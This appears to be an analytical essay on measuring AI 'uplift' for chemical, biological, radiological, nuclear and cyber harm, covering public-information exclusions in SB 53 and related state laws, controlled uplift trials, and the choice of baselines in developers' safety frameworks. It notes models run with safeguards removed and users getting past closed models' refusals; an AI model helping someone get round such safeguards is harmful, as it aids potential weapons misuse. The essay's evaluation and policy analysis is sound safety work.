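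The definition in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) excludes the risk from a model's answer if the public can already get the same information elsewhere. The public version must be "in a substantially similar form", and its source can't be a foundation model. A foundation model is a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model.

California had tried two other wordings in SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The March 2024 version had no exclusion for public information, according to the summary in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Its uplift test was whether a harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", meaning roughly one of the largest models. By August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) referred instead to harms that a model "caused or materially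 enabled", and it excluded harms resulting from information an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

| Text | Test | What counts as an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Harm would be "significantly more difficult" without the model | Anything except a covered model |
| SB 1047, August 2024 (vetoed) | Excludes harm from information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" | Sources other than a covered model or its derivatives, so smaller models could count |
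| SB 53, 2025 | Excludes risk from information public "in a substantially similar form" | Sources other than a foundation model |

The March wording was the best of the three as a measure of uplift, because it compared how hard it would be to cause the harm with and without the model. That comparison would have included all the effort of finding, selecting and correcting information. But developers would have had to estimate the difficulty, and the word "significantly" gave them little guidance.

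The phrase "ordinary person" also caused a dispute. *My takes on SB 1047*, a LessWrong post, interpreted the bill as excluding any case in which the model's information was publicly accessible anyway. A reader replied that a developer could still be liable for supplying public information if an ordinary person wouldn't know it. But the exclusion depended on access to the information, and an ordinary person can open a virology journal without understanding it. Read literally, the exclusion might have covered a chatbot that explained the journal to someone who couldn't follow it, though the word "reasonably" gave a court some room to decide otherwise.

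SB 53 is looser than the August bill in one respect and stricter in two. It drops both "reasonably" and "ordinary person", so a technical report in a single public archive might qualify as an alternative source, however hard it is to find. But the public version has to be substantially similar in form, so an answer shouldn't count as publicly available if the model put scattered facts in order or tailored the answer to a user's failed attempt. A developer also can't cite another company's chatbot or a small open model as the alternative source, an excuse that would otherwise become easier to use with every model released.

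The wording still leaves gaps. For example, somebody might post a chatbot's answer on a website, and the developer could then claim that the website is a source other than a foundation model. A court might reject that claim, but the text doesn't plainly rule it out.

The larger gap is that "the information" could mean each recommendation or the complete set. In the ten-decision example, a developer could argue that each of the ten recommendations is public in a substantially similar form and exclude them one at a time, leaving nothing to assess, even though together they raise a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 100%. "The information" is better read as the complete set of choices, which no public source contains. The same problem arises in a long conversation, where each reply might match a public page but the replies together amount to expert teaching.

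The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't excuse a model that carries out a cyberattack by itself. It also narrows what developers have to assess and report without giving chatbots permission to answer every question. A company can comply with SB 53 and still refuse all questions about nerve agents. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the exclusion among amendments that mostly narrowed the bill, including one that removed a requirement for independent audits. This suggests that legislators were, at least in part, limiting the burden on developers.

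New York and Illinois followed California. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, found that California and New York define catastrophic risk identically. The exclusion in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's exact wording. New York's governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

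The same words appear in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and that it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois does require independent audits, so an auditor may eventually have to decide what "substantially similar" means. Sharing one sentence across three states makes compliance simpler, but any mistake in it applies in all three.

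OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written partly to comply with SB 53, distinguishes levels of risk by how difficult information is to obtain. In the lowest of its three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, a model offers minimal advantage over search engines or gives minor help to experts. One example in the middle tier is accurate, detailed information that "would be difficult for a non-specialist to obtain via open internet or manuals". Information can therefore be public and still count towards the middle tier, which is a better rule than the statutory exclusion.

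The examples in the lowest tier are more doubtful. They include aggregating public information within a domain, troubleshooting common failures and giving "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters". These may well be minor conveniences for a specialist, but guidance that specifies every choice could leave a novice with one combination to try instead of 1,024. OpenAI would presumably reply that its tiers describe a model's overall ability and that the middle tier covers novices who get meaningful help. An annotator who used the lowest tier's examples to judge single answers would still pass some that help a lot.

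### What would settle it

A developer can easily test the second premise for a single answer by asking several novices to find the same information without any AI model, then recording how long they take, how many give up and how many choose a wrong version. If nearly all of them find the right answer within minutes, the availability argument holds for that answer. If the developer can only name a document that contains the answer, it has established only the first premise.

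Evidence from real cases would help with factors a test can't reproduce, such as the fear of being noticed and the number of people who try. Alexe describes a plot that Indian police disrupted in November 2025, in which a doctor trying to make ricin had used search engines and at least one chatbot for research. To learn whether the chatbot gave him any information the search engines hadn't, investigators would have to compare the two records and note what he had tried and failed to find before he turned to the chatbot.

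For a whole procedure, the most informative experiment would give three groups of novices the same harmless task, chosen to be as difficult as the dangerous one. The first group would have the internet without AI models. The second would also have a folder of all the relevant public documents, and the third would have the internet and the model. If the internet group did as well as the model group, the availability argument would be right for tasks of that kind. If only the folder group matched the model group, the model's contribution would be finding the documents. If the model group beat the folder group too, the model would be adding something that the documents don't provide on their own, and a developer could no longer defend the model's answers by pointing to the public documents.

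## What uplift trials have measured

Researchers have run simpler uplift trials since 2023, though nobody seems to have run exactly that experiment. In the usual design, they recruit people with roughly the skills of the attackers they worry about and randomly divide them into two groups. The control group may use the internet but no AI model, and the other may use both. Everyone attempts the same task with the same time limit. Judges then score the results without knowing who was in which group, and the difference between the groups' scores is the estimate of uplift.

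Researchers have to keep the control group from using AI, which is harder now that search engines show AI summaries. They also can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they can instead ask for a written plan, which experts grade for accuracy and chance of success, or assign harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills.

Writing a plan and doing laboratory work test different abilities. A planner only has to name a step, while someone in a laboratory has to carry it out, notice whether it worked and recover if it didn't. Experts who grade a plan also have to guess how it would turn out, because nobody carries it out, whereas in a laboratory an instrument can measure the result, for example by counting the living cells in a dish. Most trials have used plans because people can write one in a day or two, while a laboratory trial can take months.

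### Early studies without a control group

The first studies to get much attention did not compare chatbot users with people who had only the internet. In a 2023 classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues, for example, chatbots gave non-scientists dual-use information about biology, but nobody attempted the exercise without a chatbot.

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, reported on a larger exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Seventeen people posed as bioterrorists seeking the 1918 influenza virus and typed openly malicious requests into two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model. One was the ordinary version, and the other had been trained further to remove its safeguards. The ordinary version almost always refused, and the altered one nearly always tried to answer. After one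 to three hours, no participant had all the information they needed, although one came very close. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however well the developer had safeguarded them.

The comparison between the two versions measures how much information the safeguards withheld, not what either version added to a search engine, which participants could also use. This matters because Gopal and colleagues believed that online resources and scientific papers already contained enough information to map out several routes to the virus. A group using only the web might have done just as well or far worse.

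In *Propaganda or Science*, the blogger 1a3orn checked the citations on biological risk in a policy paper about restricting open models. He thought the best evidence was a set of statements by Anthropic about data that outsiders couldn't see, and that the rest depended on one experiment "without a control group". In November 2023, Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that AI researchers were sharing his post.

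One of the influenza study's authors wrote in an online discussion that a Google search control would have made the work substantially more rigorous. The author accepted that the study didn't show current open models making bioterrorism by non-experts significantly more likely, but stood by the claim about future models. That claim may well be right, but it depends on a forecast of how models will improve, for which the hackathon provides little evidence.

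### Trials of planning

Two trials published in 2024 included a comparison group that worked without a model. RAND, a research organisation, had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a model as well. The difference in how viable the plans were had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 had 100 participants, 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students. On ten-point scales, the model raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant once OpenAI allowed for the number of comparisons it had made.

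Both results are now mainly of historical interest. RAND used models from the summer of 2023 with their safeguards on, and one model often refused to answer. Anthropic also found no significant uplift in a 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts.

Anthropic's results changed in May 2025, when it tested whether Claude Opus 4 helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The trial compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet, with 8 to 10 participants in each group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which compares earlier trials with its own, gives the uplift as 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which the company calls AI Safety Level 3.

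That was a sensible precaution, but the figure of 2.53 is less exact than it looks. In a group of ten, one gifted planner who scores 70 points more than expected raises the average by seven points. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* also lists only descriptive ratios for this trial, with no test of whether chance could explain them. And a plan with a much higher score isn't necessarily much more likely to work, because a plan that omits an essential step will fail even if it gets everything else right. In an earlier trial that Anthropic described in March 2025, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

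Anthropic has since tested people with far more training. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with 33 participants in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with a model scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. Graders still didn't consider any of the plans fully viable.

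### Creating a plan and improving one

The largest planning trial is Amazon's, which *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* reported in July 2026. Its 527 participants had little or no relevant training, and each worked on a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. One group planned without the model and another with it. A third planned without the model for six hours, then returned on another day to spend four hours revising the plan with it. Amazon could therefore estimate separately how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one.

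Uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant, equaled at least 10% of the scale's range, and appeared both when people created plans and when they improved them. Only the radiological plans met all three criteria. Amazon then added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filter. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

In at least one domain, the model had significant effects on both creating and improving plans, but in opposite directions, so measuring only one would have given a misleading answer. A drawback of Amazon's rule is that it requires both effects, so a model that greatly helped novices create plans but did not help them improve plans they already had would not count as providing material uplift.

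Another weakness in the measure of improvement is that nobody in the trial revised a plan without the model. Some of the improvement on the second day may therefore come from four extra hours and a fresh look at the problem. A fourth group that revised its plans with only the internet would have shown how much of the improvement came from these.

The scores also depend heavily on who grades the plans. Technical experts put the average chance that a model-assisted biological plan would deliver a weapon at 7%, while experts in terrorist operations put it at 25%. The graders didn't know which plans had involved the model, so their disagreement needn't bias the comparison between plans made with and without it. But it makes these percentages poor estimates of how often real attacks would succeed.

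### Biology on a computer

The largest gains have come from trials in which people answered questions or wrote code. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of difficult biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and more than 17% with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

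The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and they rise faster than the chance of success. An increase from 5% to 17% multiplies accuracy by about 3.4, which is still a large effect, and even the bottom of the interval is well above 1.

On a practical virology test, novices with AI models scored 0.277, compared with 0.051 for novices without them and 0.222 for experts who had the internet but no model. On a molecular biology test, the experts scored higher than the novices with models, at 0.325 to 0.253. The models' safeguards made little difference, since 89.6% of the people who used models showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

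Models didn't help on only one task set, a long virology exercise in which Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper. The control group scored 0.582 and the group with models scored 0.534, which is not a meaningful difference. The researchers suspect this was because participants already had the paper, which a model might otherwise have helped them find. The result is relevant to the availability argument because it fits the idea that, for some tasks, a model mostly saves people a search. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions and some models refused to help.

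### Work in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) describes a pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task that takes about three days. On the first attempt, three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without the model, random assignment would still produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about 26% of the time.

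The researchers' observations during the pilot are more useful than its results. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The version in the final trial avoided this, but its long answers slowed some users down. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, signed up for 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Seventy-six could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. Everyone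 had four hours of training in using such models before learning which group they were in. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The five tasks together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, without using a dangerous virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

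People with models did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but leaving out those who dropped out loses some of the benefit of random assignment. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

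Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues later combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that people with AI models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 85.5% probability of some benefit. This is reasonable evidence that the models helped a little, but it is weaker than a result from a planned analysis because the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished.

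In the chat logs, the models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, which helps explain why the benefit wasn't larger. People with models first requested materials sooner than the others, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample sterile.

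### Cyberattacks

Controlled trials of cyberattacks appear to be rarer. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta had people attempt one practice attack with only the internet and then a different one with a model. Novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without it, a 22% increase that chance could explain (p = 0.34). Skilled attackers completed 6% fewer phases with the model, which chance could also easily explain (p = 0.75). No novice completed the fourth phase with or without the model.

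The order of the attempts makes these figures hard to interpret. Everyone used the model second, so their results may have been improved by practice on the first attack or worsened by tiredness. The second attack may also have been easier or harder than the first. Meta could have dealt with these problems by giving half the participants the model first and randomizing the order of the two exercises.

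Researchers have also tested whether models help defenders. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri (2025) studied 58 people who looked for fraudulent emails or signs of an intrusion. Working with a model led them to flag fewer harmless emails and miss fewer intrusions. To learn whether a model helps attackers or defenders more, a developer would need trials of both, ideally with the same model.

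Trials with human participants also become less informative about cyberattacks as models act more independently. With a model such as Astra, a novice's skill in using it matters much less, and a success rate per person doesn't capture any rise in the number of attacks. Developers may learn more by testing the model alone against realistic defences. This is less true of biology, where somebody still has to do the work by hand.

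The table below gives the main results so far.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Plan a biological attack | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Plan a biological threat | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 per condition | Plan to acquire a biological weapon | 2.53 times with Opus 4 |
| *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* | 527 | Plans in four weapons domains | Material uplift in the radiological domain only |
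| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology on a computer | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Laboratory work, first attempt | 3 of 5 with the model, 1 of 5 without |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory work, core sequence | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without |
| *CYBERSECEVAL 3* | Novices and skilled attackers | Practice cyberattacks | No significant difference |

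### What a null result can and cannot show

A null result means that chance could easily have produced the difference the researchers found, but the model may still have made a difference. How much a null result rules out depends mostly on the number of participants and how many of them succeed.

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the people with models to complete the core sequence. Experts and forecasters also guessed too high, at 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had much less chance of detecting a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. With five successes in the control group, about 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant,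 which is more than two and a half times the control group's rate.

So the trial can't distinguish a useless model from one that doubles a novice's odds of completing the sequence. But if the models of mid-2025 had made novices ten times as successful at this work, the trial would almost certainly have detected it. The result is therefore evidence against any claim made in 2025 that chatbots had already turned beginners into competent virologists.

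The interval for the combined estimate also includes effects large enough to matter. For weapons that might kill thousands of people, even a 1.42-fold gain could justify strong safeguards.

Small trials support only weak conclusions, and developers sometimes overlook this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the developer's model, Beam, with a rival model, Kimi K3, in a small trial of novices who planned how to reconstruct a virus. The report acknowledges the small sample and a "significant outlier", yet concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. Both are reasons for a weaker conclusion. Comparing two models can also show only which one helps more, unless another group works without either.

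Null results also go out of date. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory trial in August 2025, and nobody appears to have published one of similar size with 2026 models. Anthropic's trials went from no significant uplift with Claude 3 to a ratio of 2.53 with Opus 4 in about a year, although the participants and tasks differed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, reports that controlled studies found limited evidence of substantial uplift beyond internet access. That fairly describes the laboratory work and the early planning trials, but it doesn't establish how much uplift current models provide.

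Participants may also have used the models badly. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the people given access to models never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model work out what went wrong. Someone intent on an attack could practise for months and might get much more out of the same model. But the evidence for this explanation is mixed, because people who used the models more heavily were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

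Participants in the trial had an easier task than a real attacker would. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, and participants didn't have to buy materials, avoid suspicion or join the separate tasks into one project. This probably raised success rates in both groups, so the rates are weak evidence of how many novices could build a virus on their own. It is less clear whether these conditions made the models' contribution look larger or smaller. For example, a model might be unusually helpful with setting up a laboratory, which nobody in the trial had to do.

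### Why benchmark scores are a poor substitute

Benchmarks are tests that researchers give to the model alone, and they cost much less than trials. On the practical virology test that Zhang and colleagues also used, the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in 2025 that models with tools such as web search could increasingly design workable laboratory protocols by themselves.

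In Hong and colleagues' trial, novices given models from the same period completed the core sequence no more often than people without them. One likely reason is that experts write benchmark questions, using the correct terms and including the details that matter. A novice may not know which details matter, what to ask next, or when an answer is wrong. Benchmarks also can't test whether someone's hands are steady or whether a sample looks contaminated.

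People can do worse with a model than the model does alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 0.492, almost twice the 0.253 that novices scored with models. About half of the novices expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed, and some probably rejected correct answers. But a model's benchmark score isn't a reliable upper limit on what people can achieve with it. On one set of very hard questions, novices with models scored 0.278, against 0.211 for the best model alone. Some of that lead may be spurious, because a few participants found questions from that test posted online.

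Benchmarks are still useful for deciding when to run a trial. A model that can't answer basic questions about a procedure is unlikely to help a novice with it, so a developer can save the expense of a trial. A high score means only that the model might help.

### A trial that would settle the disagreement

People who study these risks mostly disagree about whether current models would let someone complete dangerous laboratory work that they would otherwise fail. A trial could answer this for a harmless task of similar difficulty. It would need the best current models with their safeguards off, including systems that can search, run code and plan for themselves. Participants should have weeks to learn to use them well. They should include both novices and people with some training in biology, since those with training can ask better questions and spot more of a model's mistakes.

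Choosing the task is the hardest part of designing an uplift trial. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend one that almost nobody in the control group can finish, since a trial can't detect much benefit from a model if most people succeed without it. The trial by Hong and colleagues shows that a task can also be so hard that almost nobody in either group finishes it. A good compromise is a task that most people fail without a model, divided into stages, with everyone attempting each stage even if they failed the one before. Researchers could then see which stages a model helps with, and a person who failed the first stage would still provide evidence about the rest.

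A harder task also requires a larger trial. If 6.6% of the control group succeed, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. With the same 39 sessions, the trial would take 78,000 hours of laboratory time. If 20% of the control group succeed, about 60 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling to 40%. Researchers could find such a task by trying several on small groups first.

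Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that uplift trials should aim for statistical significance, because people vary so much and success is so hard to measure. They would prefer a detailed record of what each person did. The red-button episode shows that such records are valuable, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know whether a gap of three successes to one is more than luck. A large trial can provide both the detailed records and enough data to judge whether a gap is luck.

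Before a trial starts, people who disagree about whether models provide material uplift should write down which results would change their minds. They might agree that models provide it if the whole confidence interval for the ratio lies above 1.5, and that models don't if the whole interval lies below. If the interval included 1.5, they would have to recruit more people or accept that the trial hadn't settled the question. Without such an agreement, one side could read a ratio of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, as reassurance and the other could read it as a warning.

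## Compared with what, and for whom

If researchers gave the control group in an uplift trial a rival company's chatbot, the measured uplift would probably shrink, even though the tested model was the same. An uplift figure therefore means little without its counterfactual baseline, and developers have chosen different baselines.

### One model, four verdicts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model gives a novice a 12% chance of completing a dangerous task. The table compares the model with four things the novice might use instead.

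| What the novice has without the new model | Chance without it | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools of 2021 | 2% | 10 | 6 |
| A current search engine with AI summaries | 4% | 8 | 3 |
| The best freely downloadable model | 9% | 3 | 1.3 |
| The best rival chatbot, if it answers | 11% | 1 | 1.1 |

A developer that adds safeguards whenever a model at least doubles a novice's chances would add them only under the first two baselines.

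A rival's chatbot may be just as capable but refuse the request, leaving the novice with the search engine. A fair comparison therefore uses what a malicious user can actually get from the rival. Refusals don't always work, however. Kapoor and colleagues warn against treating closed models as intrinsically safer than open ones, because users can sometimes get past a closed model's safeguards.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI from those that include the most dangerous models already available, and reports that developers are inconsistent about which they use. The risk models in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) start from a world without language models, which lets the researchers estimate the baseline from past attacks and incident reports.

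In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. Microsoft's comparison included open models that anyone could already download. Amazon compared its models with "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include other companies' models.

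Under Meta's wording, a model met the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same week, and an attacker could succeed with either. Each company can truthfully say that the attack would have happened without its model, so on a literal reading neither model is critical.

Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to a legal problem about asbestos. A miner develops cancer after working in five mines, and exposure at any two of them would have been enough to cause it. Each mine owner can say that the miner would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold every owner liable.

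### Why OpenAI chose 2021

OpenAI doesn't explain why its High threshold for biological and chemical capability uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline. The best clue is its "net new" criterion, which mentions the tools of 2021 alongside having no access to frontier AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so someone limited to the tools of 2021 has search engines and textbooks but no capable chatbot.

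A fixed baseline year also prevents each new model from looking harmless merely because the previous one was nearly as dangerous. In the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI compared models with "existing resources (e.g., textbooks, search engines)" and gave no date. As search engines added AI, a reviewer could have read this wording as allowing a higher baseline.

The choice of baseline year can decide whether an AI system reaches a hazard threshold. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI used its researchers' productivity in 2024 as the baseline. thezvi pointed out in 2025 that with a 2021 baseline, the company would already have been very close to its High threshold, and he asked why it got to "start the clock" in 2024. OpenAI may have wanted a year whose pace of research it could still measure, but his objection stands because a later baseline leaves out more of the acceleration.

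Fixed baselines also become harder to test. Researchers can't easily recreate the internet of 2021, and each year fewer volunteers will be accustomed to working without AI. More importantly, a developer can't learn from a comparison with 2021 whether its own refusals still make a difference. If attackers can get the same help from another company, a model may be far more dangerous than anything available in 2021 while its safeguards prevent very little harm.

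### When a rival has no comparable safeguards

The "Marginal risk" clause in OpenAI's framework covers cases where a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support its claim to be more protective.

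The clause leaves the threshold unchanged. OpenAI's model would still count as High when compared with the tools of 2021, and the rival's release would affect only how strong OpenAI's safeguards had to be. This is a reasonable way to combine the baselines, since the 2021 comparison measures the danger, while comparison with the rival's model measures what a safeguard can still prevent.

But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't attach the three conditions to this routine review, so a rival's model could influence a decision without any public announcement.

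thezvi thinks the requirement to announce an adjustment gives companies good incentives, because it draws attention to whoever behaved recklessly first. He would go further and make OpenAI name the rival and explain what it did. He also worries that two companies could each claim to be responding to the other. To prevent this, he suggests that a trusted third party confirm that OpenAI's model is no more capable than the rival's and that its protections include all of the rival's and more.

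An outside check would help because companies know little about each other's models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, it was still unsure whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold. To judge a competitor's model, it would have to rely partly on public claims, which may exaggerate what the model can do, and it might not see every safeguard. Commercial pressure also encourages companies to overestimate a rival model's abilities and underestimate its safeguards. As Williams and colleagues explain, both mistakes would encourage a company to weaken its own safeguards.

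Anthropic's policies came to give more weight to what competitors do. Its original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", in consultation with governments. By May 2025, it could lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent measures had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds or was "on track to imminently pass" it. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

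Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's report that month, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. A rival's progress can therefore affect whether Anthropic keeps building a model as well as how it protects one. The company has a case, because a less careful developer might overtake it if it paused without a lead, but the change also makes it less likely to pause when competitors are close.

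*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns about counting models that competitors are only expected to release. Each company could then behave recklessly in part because it expected the others to do so. Anthropic's 2025 wording was open to this danger because it didn't require a rival to have released anything.

### Ten small steps

A moving baseline can hide a large change even if every developer measures accurately. Suppose ten models come out one after another, each 10% more capable than the last, and each developer compares its model only with the previous one. Every developer reports a 10% gain, which looks minor, but the tenth model is about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as capable as the one that preceded the series.

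Suppose an attacker's chance of success rises in proportion to capability, and people make 1,000 attempts with each model. If 50 attempts succeeded before the series began, about 130 succeed with the tenth model. The first release adds 5 successes and the tenth adds about 12, although both developers report the same 10% increase.

If each release adds 10% to the one before, a developer that compares only consecutive releases and adds safeguards only for gains of more than 20% will never add any. If it compared each release with the starting point instead, it would add them at the second release, when the total gain reached 21%. The problem remains if ten different companies make the releases, and it may be worse, because no company is responsible for the total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the combined risk from all models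 rises without anyone detecting it.

European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but much more strictly, requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the state of the art. If each new train is at least as safe as the last, risk stays the same or falls as the baseline moves. AI developers instead ask whether a model adds only a little risk. If the baseline moves with each new model, that rule sets no limit on the total risk added over time.

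The strongest objection concerns models that anyone can download. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers shouldn't judge an open release against their previous one, because they can't withdraw downloaded copies. Each open release therefore raises the baseline permanently.

### Refusing what anyone can download

The same permanence supports the case for a moving baseline. If a downloadable model already answers a question well, an attacker refused by a chatbot can use that model instead, so the refusal protects nobody. Comparing the chatbot with the tools of 2021 would show a large uplift, but refusing wouldn't remove the tools released since then. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to releases, saying that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are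 already cheap and accessible.

This is a strong argument, but only if nearly all attackers switch to a downloadable model after a refusal. Some may not know which model would help them, or may lack the hardware or skill to run it. If 100 people would have used a chatbot for an attack, and 80 of them turn to an equally good downloadable model after it refuses, the refusal has stopped the other 20 from getting that help.

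Attackers can also use several models together. One might be good at writing software and another at planning, so a second unguarded model could provide extra help even if it was no more capable overall than the first. Williams and colleagues think two such models would probably help an attacker more than one would.

The argument fails entirely for harm to a chatbot's own users, because a competitor's behaviour does nothing to protect them. If a company weakens its protections against encouraging suicide because a competitor's are weak, more vulnerable people will encounter a dangerous chatbot.

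Even when a refusal prevents harm, it may stop doing so once downloadable models catch up. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year at the task in the table, and a closed model would give them a 12% chance of success, compared with 9% for the best downloadable model. Refusing prevents about 30 successes a year while that gap lasts. If a downloadable model catches up after six months, the refusals will have prevented about 15 successes, and if it catches up after three months, seven or eight. A developer should therefore estimate how long a closed model's uplift over downloadable ones will last, as well as how large it is.

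A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them. A software company might use that time to repair the flaws a new model can find, before an equally capable model becomes downloadable. Preparing a vaccine or improving the screening of laboratory orders may take much longer. Since developers keep releasing more capable closed models, some new answers will always be worth protecting for a while, even as old ones become freely available.

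The risk-management framework for open models goes too far when it recommends lighter measures for releases well below the most capable closed models. Those closed models may refuse dangerous requests, so an open model well behind them could still be the most capable one that will help an attacker. An open release should be compared with the help attackers can already get.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects to the whole approach on moral grounds. It says "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes an acceptable excuse, but probably not when a company is putting everyone's lives at risk. It argues that developers should instead coordinate to avoid building AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. This is a persuasive argument about what companies should do as a group, but it doesn't show that one company acting alone would save anyone by withholding what a downloadable model already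 provides.

### Whose uplift counts

Novices and experts need different kinds of help because they fail at different points. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that making a known weapon takes only routine laboratory work, which a novice completes 5% of the time and an expert 90%. A model that teaches laboratory skills might raise the novice's chance to 40% and leave the expert's at 90%.

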